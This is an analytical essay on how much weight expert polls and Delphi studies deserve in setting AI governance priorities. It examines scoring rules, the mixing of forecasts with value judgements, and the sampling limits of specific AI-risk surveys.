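# How much weight expert polls deserve in setting AI governance priorities

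## Kinds of expert poll and how they reach AI policy

An expert poll is any collection of experts' answers to fixed questions. Governments, charitable funders and AI companies use such polls to help decide which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle first, such as cyberattacks, the loss of human control over AI systems, or the concentration of power in a few firms. The people who have to act on a poll usually see only a brief summary of it. For example, an official drawing up next year's budget may hear only that most experts ranked one risk first, and must then decide whether to shift money, staff or legislation towards it.

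That sentence could describe a show of hands among forty people in a conference room, several thousand completed questionnaires, or a panel of twenty who revised their answers over half a year. "Most" could mean 51% or 95%. The experts might have judged how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or where extra money would do the most good. An official deciding how far to rely on the result has to find out these details, starting with the kind of poll.

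### The main methods

A live poll is a vote among people attending or invited to the same meeting. It is quick and cheap, and it records the views of whoever turned up. The vote can still be private. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) describes a conference-room device that gave each participant a small terminal with two knobs, one for their answer and one for their confidence in it. Software discounted low-confidence answers and displayed the spread of opinion to the room.

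In an expert survey, each person answers a questionnaire once, on their own. Organisers often send it to a whole defined group, such as everyone who published a paper at a particular conference, because they want to draw conclusions about that group.

A Delphi study is an anonymous survey repeated in rounds, so that panellists can see the group's answers and reasons and revise their own. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) defines the procedure by three features: anonymous response, repetition with controlled feedback, and a group answer that statistically aggregates the individual answers from the last round. According to Gordon, most panels have 15 to 35 members, whom organisers choose for their knowledge rather than to form a representative sample. Gordon therefore cautions that one panel's results do not predict what a larger population, or even a second Delphi panel, would answer. The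 accurate summary of a majority view on a 25-member panel is thus "most of these 25 people" rather than "most experts".

Officials may also come across three methods that add some check on the answers:

- Structured elicitation draws probabilities from experts by a set procedure, often with test questions whose answers the organisers already know. Results on the test questions measure how reliable each expert is, and organisers can give the better performers more weight.
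- In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. A trader who is wrong loses the stake.
- In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Over many questions each contestant builds up a measured record, and a person with an outstanding one may earn the label "superforecaster".

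Respondents to an ordinary poll face no penalty for a bad answer, and in most cases nobody goes back to see who was right.

### Probabilities, averages and scores

Some polls collect rankings or ratings, and others collect probabilities that a given event will happen by a given date. Brown (1970), in *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems*, argued that experts on political, economic and military problems should answer in probabilities. A probability shows compactly how unsure the expert is. An analyst can also put it straight into a decision model or combine it with other people's forecasts, which is hard to do with a phrase like "a serious possibility".

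Combining several probabilities requires a rule, and the choice of rule can matter more than any single expert's answer. Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The mean (the sum divided by five) is 15.6%, and the median (the middle answer) is 5%. A funder who multiplies probability by expected damage would rate the risk about three times as high using the mean as using the median, because one expert answered 60%.

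Dalkey showed that using the median or the mean is safer than picking one expert at random, at least when nobody can tell which experts know more. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far off as it is, and those people make up at least half the group. The same reasoning applies if the truth lies below. The mean's error is never larger than the average error of the individual answers. Dalkey rightly called this a near-tautology and "a very weak statement", because it only compares the panel with its own members. The guarantee still holds if all five experts are badly wrong, even though the median is then badly wrong too.

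Judging the quality of forecasts requires comparing them with events. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. A single outcome is almost no evidence of calibration, since a 70% forecast allows for the event not happening.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 70% a hundred times, and sees exactly seventy of the events occur, is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.7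 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is only slightly better than always answering 50%, because the forecasts do not distinguish the seventy events that happened from the thirty that did not.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an expert believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating a risk to attract attention, or understating it to look sober, therefore makes the expected score worse. This incentive works only if the expert cares about the score and the question eventually has an answer. A vote that one risk should come first can't be given a Brier score because there is no outcome to compare it with.

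### RAND and the case for asking experts

Systematic polling of experts developed at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked largely for the US Air Force. Its staff had to advise on future weapons and wars with little data. According to Gordon, they reasoned that experts are more likely than other people to be right about their own field, particularly when they agree, but that when experts meet in person, things that have little to do with the question influence the result. The loudest person can win, and people hate to abandon a position in front of their peers.

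One early RAND project pooled the published tips of horse-racing handicappers to find a way of combining them that would beat any single handicapper. Racing was convenient because the results came in within 24 hours. The Delphi method followed, and its first exercise, by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, used experts to estimate bombing requirements. Dalkey dates the method to 1953, but *H2O*, a history by Rescher, a philosopher who worked with both men at RAND, cites a memorandum from a year or two earlier. The method reached academic journals only in 1963, according to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a survey of the literature.

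A year later Gordon and Helmer published a long-range forecast of science and technology that made Delphi famous. Its 82 panellists included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Gordon later counted oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation among its hits, and fusion power, limited weather control and a crewed Mars landing among its misses. He picked these examples from his own forecast in what he calls a cursory review, so they don't yield a success rate.

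Helmer and Nicholas Rescher gave the deeper justification for all this in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, published in *Management Science* in 1959. Theirs is still probably the best argument for consulting experts at all.

It challenged an influential view of science, proposed in 1948 by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. On their account, prediction is the same deduction made before the event. If that is right, a field with no well-tested laws cannot predict anything, and its experts can offer only hunches.

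Helmer and Rescher replied that explanation and prediction share a logical structure in the exact sciences but not in the inexact ones. They counted engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact (RAND edition, catalogued under Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960). Because prediction in these fields differs from explanation, it can have its own tools. They named two: the systematic use of expert judgement, and simulation, including war games.

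*Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, a later article on Helmer's thought, explains how a prediction can be made without a strict derivation. Helmer held that forecasters can treat the "quasi-laws" of social science in the same way as the laws of physics. One quasi-law might be that firms racing for a market tend to cut back on testing. It has exceptions, so nobody can deduce from it what a particular AI company will do next year, but someone who knows the company can often make a better guess than the quasi-law alone would support. Helmer thought that a prediction's force came from this kind of thinking, which, Rescher reports, experts can often only partly put into words.

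This seems to me too strong to dismiss on the ground that AI forecasting is not yet a science.

A minister who ignores experts until their field has scientific laws must still make decisions in the meantime, and those will also rest on judgement, most likely that of someone less informed. The argument supports using expert judgement in general, but it doesn't show that any particular expert is reliable. Astrologers also have a large store of know-how that they can't fully articulate. Useful experts differ from astrologers in having a record of being right, which the racing tipsters built up daily and a specialist in catastrophic AI risk may never acquire.

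Such questions fall along a scale that Dalkey described, from knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, to speculation, which has little or none. Dalkey used "opinion" for the claims in between, which people have some reason to believe but which have a fair chance of being false. Whether current AI models can find flaws in software is now close to knowledge, but whether AI will concentrate political power over the next twenty years is opinion at best. Dalkey thought that pooling many people's judgments helped with opinion, but doubted that "refined speculation" would be much use to a decision-maker.

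Delphi soon drew criticism, some of it at RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) measured the technique against the standards of the day for sampling, test design and the use of experts, and judged it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires and keep it only as an informal aid to thinking. Rescher also describes forecasters' disillusionment with the method, but blames the wider decline of futures research partly on the public mood after Vietnam and a run of industrial disasters. Neither point refutes the 1959 paper, because experts can be worth asking even if Delphi is a poor way to ask them.

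### From poll to policy

Organisers often say that a poll "informed policy", and an official may take that as a reason to trust it. The phrase can mean that the poll changed a decision, which can be demonstrated if the record shows what the decision-makers intended beforehand, what they did afterwards, and that the poll was the reason for the change. Far more often, it means only that somebody cited the poll or sent it to people with power. On the available evidence, three recent consultations on AI governance fall into this weaker category.

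The largest consultation preceded the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris in February 2025. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports that four French organisations, including the National Digital Council, gathered the views of more than 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations. At an official side event, 61 participants heard the results and submitted proposals through a live polling platform. The organisers condensed these into 15 priorities and then into 10. In an online survey, 44 civil society organisations, think tanks and academic institutions ranked the final 10, with a first place earning 10 points, a second place 9, and so on. Legally binding "red lines" for certain AI systems ranked highest, with an average of 7.25 points, and regular AI summits ranked lowest, with 3.16.

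Each stage of this process visibly shaped the next, but the link to government decisions is much weaker. Jeanmaire and colleagues list things that the Summit launched, such as a leaderboard for the energy use of AI models, but do not trace any of them to the consultation. The ranking took place after the Summit, and the researchers addressed it to later processes, including the next summit in India and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They caution that the sample is modest and that the ranking is a starting point for discussion. In their conclusion, however, they write that the same 44 responses provide "a clear mandate for AI governance", so an official who reads only that section gets a much stronger claim than the survey can support.

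Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) included policymakers in a smaller study, *Governing rapid technological change*. They used a Policy Delphi, which aims to map disagreements over policy rather than find consensus as a standard Delphi does. Of the 203 specialists in European AI policy they invited in 2024, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Five respondents in each round worked for the European Commission or the European Parliament. The panel broadly agreed that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical detail.

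Having officials on the panel gives its ideas a direct route into government, but Ojanen and colleagues report no decision that changed as a result. They attribute the Commission's later proposal to loosen some EU digital rules to geopolitical competition. The researchers also departed from the usual Delphi procedure because they wanted a wide range of views. They admitted new experts in the second round, showed panellists only general findings from the first, and did not ask them to revise their earlier answers. The label "two-round Delphi" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that 29 people refined a shared judgement.

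Some lists of expert priorities do not come from a poll. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, wrote *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* with help from its policy steering committee. The list covers the governance of AI agents, public reporting by developers, international coordination and three other areas. The document names twenty contributors from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the OECD, research institutes and advocacy groups. It does not include a questionnaire, a vote count or a rule for combining the contributors' views into six priorities. An official can weigh the contributors' experience and the reasons they offer, but cannot tell whether all twenty or only a few backed the first priority.

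## Separating facts, forecasts and values in a priority poll

Even with a complete vote count, an official would be unsure what voters meant by putting a risk first, because voters who make the same forecasts can put different risks first.

### What goes into a priority

A ranking of priorities combines at least five judgements, and they differ in what could prove them wrong.

| Judgement | Example | What could settle it |
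|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | Will AI-driven fraud cost households $50 billion by 2030? | Events |
| How bad it would be | How many people would lose their savings, and how does that compare with a death? | Events settle the number of victims, but not the comparison |
| How far action would reduce it | Would stricter identity checks at banks prevent most of the fraud? | Trials, or a comparison with countries that tried it |
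| What action would cost | How much would the checks cost, and how many honest customers would they lock out? | Accounts and records |
| Whose losses count most | Should a pensioner's loss count for more than a shareholder's? | No evidence can settle it |

Anyone can check a fact about the present now, such as whether criminals already use AI to imitate customers' voices, but must wait to check a forecast. No event can refute a value judgement. Specialists know more of the facts than other people do, and this may improve their forecasts. Their training doesn't make them better judges of how many dollars a life is worth, although they may have thought about it for longer than the official has.

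Experts who agree on forecasts can still rank risks differently because their values differ. For example, two experts, Ana and Ben, might agree that over the next five years there is a 60% chance of AI-driven fraud costing $50 billion, and a 2% chance of an AI-assisted pathogen killing 100,000 people. Multiplying probability by size gives an expected loss of $30 billion from fraud and 2,000 deaths from the pathogen. Ana thinks society should spend up to $10 million to prevent a death, so she values the expected deaths at $20 billion and ranks fraud first. Ben's figure is $20 million, so he values them at $40 billion and ranks the pathogen first. The order flips at $15 million per death, and Ana and Ben could not use a forecast to decide whether the right figure is above or below that. If Ben counted each dollar lost to fraud double because most victims are poor, he would also rank fraud first.

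Suppose the poll asks where the next $100 million should go. Ana and Ben agree that spending it on fraud prevention would cut expected fraud losses by 2%, or $600 million. Spending it on the pathogen instead would lower the chance of an outbreak from 2% to 1.8% and save 200 lives on average. Ana values those lives at $2 billion and Ben at $4 billion, so both now put the pathogen first, even though Ana still thinks fraud is the bigger risk.

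The benefit of an action per dollar is (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* ÷ *c*, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of the harm without and with the action, *L* is how bad the harm is, and *c* is the action's cost. Only *L* depends on values. A poll about the size of a risk covers only *p*₀ and *L*, and a poll that asks for "priorities" leaves each respondent to decide which terms to include.

### The MIT Delphi study

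A Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), collected several of these judgements separately. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the study and published it in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed the design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the analysis.

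To qualify, a participant needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people from its own database and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It could track 826 of these invitations, and 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, where the team could not count how many people saw the invitation but did not respond. About 79% of the experts who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Nine worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments.

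The experts answered online in three rounds. In September 2025 they gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments from other panellists, and could revise their own answers. The team repeated this in November, and 214 people finished all three rounds.

The list had 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency (coincidentally also the number of completed invitations). For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over five years. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion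 in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

Experts did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current practices and add no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the results for the five risks with the highest average severity.

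| Risk | Raters | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
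| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how close it is to the truth.

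The top five differ by only 0.05 points in severity, so their order means very little. The list also depends on the measure. Experts put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 17% for AI systems pursuing their own goals and 12.8% for false information, yet false information made the top five because average severity also counts moderate harms. An official most worried about the worst outcomes would want a different list from one who cares about everyday damage, and the data can't show which official is right.

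News coverage blurred this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presents the five as the risks with the highest probabilities, but false information is not one of the most probable. The article opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and gives the full definition only later. An expert who expected AI-assisted cyberattacks to cost $100 billion and kill nobody would also have put points on "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have concentrated on the type of harm they could picture most easily, and that the thresholds for different types may not be equally bad. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion values a life at $100,000, a hundredth of Ana's figure. The researchers had to build some such comparison into the scale before anyone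 could use it to make a forecast.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for separate risks into a chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But they did not ask for a joint probability, and the risks are probably correlated. Some overlap by definition, because an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

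#### Severity and concern

All 272 experts also answered a simpler question, in which they saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that most concerned them as sources of harm over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of the panel. The top risk received about twice that share, but almost three-quarters of the panel did not pick it.

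Only three of the five risks rated most severe are among the top five concerns. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score but is missing from the top concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may worry more about risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale left out. Both explanations are plausible, but it is impossible to tell from the data which is right, partly because self-declared specialists rated severity while everyone chose concerns. An official could therefore get a different list of priorities from an accurate summary of the study, depending on which question it reported.

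#### What the panel was not asked

The researchers did not ask which measures would work, which is the most serious gap for anyone setting a budget. They write that they prioritised risks by perceived danger and did not address tractability, meaning how easily action could reduce a risk. They also did not ask about the costs and side effects of acting. Of the terms in the formula, the panel supplied *p*₀ and part of *L*.

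Comparing the two scenarios does not reliably recover the missing terms. With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while that from power centralisation fell by about two-fifths. The larger fall does not necessarily mean that an AI race is easier to control. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have pictured voluntary company standards and another a treaty. They also note that risks with higher starting values had more room to fall. And because the scenario applied every mitigation at once, it cannot show what the next $100 million would achieve for any one risk.

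The panel rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. It rated AI users and members of the public as highly vulnerable, with little or moderate responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) got the highest responsibility ratings for nearly every risk. These ratings showed the clearest agreement in the study, though agreement was weaker in the middle of the scale than at the ends.

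Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as mostly empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed. They regard disagreement about responsibility as mostly normative, because it depends on how to divide blame between the company that supplied the computers and the one that built the product. The panellists' comments on discrimination support this distinction. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that if makers are held responsible for stabbings, they will sell only blunt knives. Another thought that cloud providers carried heavy responsibility because they decide which tools for detecting bias are available, and at what price. These two panellists could agree on how a biased hiring system came about and still disagree about who was to blame.

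These answers are harder to interpret because the definition combined who should act, who can act and who contributes to the harm, and respondents gave one rating for all three. A respondent who rated governments highly could therefore have been making a moral claim that they should act or a factual claim that they can.

The researchers list further limits. Their panellists specialise in AI risk but have no measured forecasting records, and forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities for much larger disasters. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the figure that drew the headlines. The formal test for consensus applied only to vulnerability and responsibility, so "18 of 24" is a count of averages that no minimum share of the panel had to endorse.

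The material written for the public gives these cautions much less emphasis. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's results page, says that "experts point to three implications": stronger controls, enforceable rules and, for some risks, international coordination. It adds that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The panel did not vote on these conclusions, though they may be sensible. The paper makes the same claim about risk frameworks, but one of its footnotes describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. How much danger a society should tolerate is a value judgement, and it would be odd to accept the same probability of a million deaths as of a $100 billion loss, which is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output.

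### Forecasts that turn into verdicts

A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, shows the same slide from a forecast to a judgement, and its exact questions are public. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses from foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. CFR recruited respondents by email from its members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who gave details, 84% lived in North America, and 39% rated themselves familiar or very familiar with technical developments in AI, compared with 73% for international relations.

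The core questions were forecasts for 2035. On a sliding scale, more than 80% of respondents expected international AI governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. They split on whether the ability to build the most advanced AI would stay with two or three actors (46%) or spread to dozens (54%). Answers bunched at the two ends, with only 10% near the middle, so an average would have reflected few respondents' views. Respondents aged 35 to 49 were more likely to expect concentration (61%) than those aged 65 and over (32%).

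CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* includes a question on how well domestic institutions, such as courts and regulators, will have kept pace with AI "by 2035". Only 5% chose one of the favourable answers. The results page reports this as 5% who believe that institutions "were keeping pace", and the summary article, Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, puts it under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing". Both present a forecast about institutions nine years from now as a judgement of how governments are performing today.

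Two other findings changed in the same way. Respondents rated how far each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within three years, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In the summary, an accident is "the most likely trigger for change", although a binding treaty also passed 70% and no question covered which event was most likely to happen. Respondents also chose where the gap between institutions and AI was most likely to cause instability, from a list that included job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture (companies gaining control over their regulators). Brandt and Segal report these as "top concerns", but a person can think job losses are the most likely cause of instability and still be far more concerned about surveillance.

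Parts of the questionnaire handle values carefully. Before asking respondents to rank four possible futures by stability, CFR defined stability by the likelihood of great power conflict, crisis and systemic disruption, and excluded the survival of any existing order. Respondents could therefore answer the same question whether they would welcome or dread a new world order. But they had no such definition of "keeping pace" for the item on institutions, so two people could look at the same courts and regulators in 2035 and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

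### What experts may settle

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson sharply separates values from forecasts by proposing a form of government in which citizens would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might include income, health, leisure and inequality. Traders would then bet on what that measure will be if a proposed policy passes and what it will be if the policy fails. Bets would be called off if their condition did not occur. If market prices clearly showed that traders expected the policy to raise welfare, it would become law.

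Hanson complains that governments often ignore people who know better, but does not want to put experts in charge, because they might serve themselves and, once in power, would soon stop being the relevant experts. Hanson thinks an official advisory role creates similar problems, which directly challenges the use of priority polls.

A ministry could borrow futarchy's division of labour without adopting futarchy itself. It could decide how to weigh deaths, money and democratic freedoms, and then ask experts only how likely each outcome is with and without a given policy. Ana and Ben could both answer such a poll without their values affecting the result. But values and beliefs are hard to separate, as the economist Tyler Cowen has objected. The MIT researchers had to decide what counts as a catastrophe before they could ask about one. And some values only become clear when people learn from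 the forecasts what they would have to give up. An official would probably need to go back and forth between values and forecasts a few times.

Roger Pielke, a political scientist, is more concerned with how advice affects the choices open to a decision-maker. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he describes "issue advocates", who try to narrow the options, often to one. The "honest broker of policy alternatives" instead tries "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", a definition quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*. Pielke considers open advocacy a normal part of democracy, but he worries about stealth advocacy, in which scientists argue for a policy while presenting themselves as neutral.

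By this standard, the MIT results page advocates particular policies while presenting them as expert findings. An honest broker could have used the same data to set out several responses to a risk, such as liability for developers, limits on deployment, a pause in development, or helping society to adapt, and to explain what the panel did and did not know about each. Saeri and colleagues mention most of these options in their paper. They had no estimates of how well any option would work, which was a good reason to leave the choice open.

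Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, makes a related criticism of expert committees, which face constant pressure to agree. He argues that they would often serve policy better by laying out the competing views and explaining why specialists read the evidence differently. Their advice would also be conditional, showing which conclusions follow from which assumptions. The MIT study could do this by presenting the people who gave catastrophe a very low probability alongside those who gave it a high one, with each group's reasons. Few of them may have given an estimate close to the 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities.

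Supporters of plural advice tend to play down the risk that an official who receives six well-argued positions can choose the convenient one and still claim expert backing. This risk is smaller when the advisers also report how many people hold each view and which evidence would change their minds.

#### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

All of this assumes that experts can at least supply usable forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) deny this for the most extreme case, human extinction caused by AI. They accept that one can in principle assign a probability to a unique event. But they argue that governments need to justify burdensome policies to the people who bear the burden, such as developers who might be forbidden to release their models openly, and that nobody can supply that justification.

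They consider three ways to defend a probability. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. An astronomer can rely on a model: thousands of small asteroid impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics gives the size that would cause a global disaster. No comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, on which forecasters differ by orders of magnitude.

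Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent forecasting record is almost no evidence of skill at predicting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Reporting *q* when the truth is *p* worsens the expected Brier score by (*q* − *p*)². Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those the average penalty is 0.01² ÷ 3. Across all the questions, G's score is worse by about 0.0000003. Because luck also affects the scores, detecting a gap that small would take on the order of a trillion questions.

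The trillion figure depends heavily on the set-up, however. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. If all of those questions concern events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would do. So it is possible in principle to catch people who exaggerate rare dangers, but nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the lack of comparable events is therefore strong.

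They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and present the total. They would still use forecasts of AI's economic effects or of well-defined technical milestones, where forecasters can build a relevant track record. For the larger dangers, they favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

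Their argument applies unevenly to the MIT study. Cybercrime has already caused losses, and Saeri and colleagues say such precedents can partly anchor an estimate. They add that no precedents exist for AI systems with goals of their own or for extreme concentrations of power. An official could reasonably give more weight to the panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks than to the nearly identical figure for dangerous capabilities.

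Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, gave the most direct reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates, using words such as "negligible" that readers understand very differently. Numbers also make changes in opinion visible. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that numbers can be clearer than prose, but it does not answer the objection about extinction, because events settled the Ukraine question within three months. For long-range risks, Hickman suggests watching who keeps misjudging short-range developments in AI. This gives some evidence about who understands the technology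 better, though understanding next year's models may be a poor guide to whether they could kill everyone.

A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is probably the better reply. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase it, and a cautious government should want policies that work whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a respectable principle of liberal government, but it is a value judgement about which mistake is worse. Someone who thinks failing to prevent a catastrophe is as bad as imposing a needless restriction can share all their doubts about the numbers and still reject their conclusion.

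A middle position is to ask experts for more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to separate randomness from ignorance. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, a natural estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. The evidence supports a star on only 1/6 of rolls, which Lohn calls Belief. It rules a star out on 2/6 and leaves one possible on 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 reflects what you don't know about the hidden faces.

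Lohn proposes recording an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has strong evidence against catastrophe, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 has almost no evidence either way. If asked for a single probability, both could say 25%, because a quarter of the evidence each has points to catastrophe. A poll could reveal the difference by also asking how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against.

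This would have improved the MIT study, where the panel's figures of 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities may rest on very different amounts of evidence. It would not produce a ranking by itself. Where experts know little, almost every disaster is highly plausible and almost none has much positive support, so an official must still decide how much to spend guarding against disasters nobody can rule out.

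## Checking who was asked and who answered

Two groups can give very different answers to almost the same question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. Organisers of a public event at Harvard University later asked their audience an adapted version before the event began, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The slight change in wording may explain some of the gap, as may the large improvement in AI during the two years between the surveys. But much of the gap probably arose because people who go to an event about AI and extinction tend to be worried already.

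An expert poll has a selection effect when the people who answer differ from the group they supposedly represent. This can happen when organisers decide who counts as an expert, when they choose which experts to invite, and when some of those experts don't reply.

### Who counts as an expert

A poll's definition of expertise can favour one answer before anyone is invited. In the MIT Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 269 of the 272 panellists qualified through at least two years' work on AI risk, and people who consider a risk trivial seldom work on it for that long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers in general may instead over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. These people may expect powerful AI sooner, but they don't necessarily expect it to be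 safe.

Other organisers poll experts from outside AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. They have probably had more practice than most computer scientists at weighing a threat against a strategic advantage, but less at judging what AI models can do.

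Studies that define AI researchers narrowly can also get very different answers from studies that define them broadly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed people who had written AI preprints, including those who apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects, and analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, defined as a catastrophic or irreversible disaster caused by advanced AI. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse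 (10%), misinformation (9%) or the impact on jobs (7%).

Differences in the questions explain some of this contrast. An interviewee could call several risks "most severe and urgent", while a survey respondent had to name a single worry. The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the written answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%), which many safety specialists would group together with the 3%. Combining them would give at most about 10%, roughly level with malicious use.

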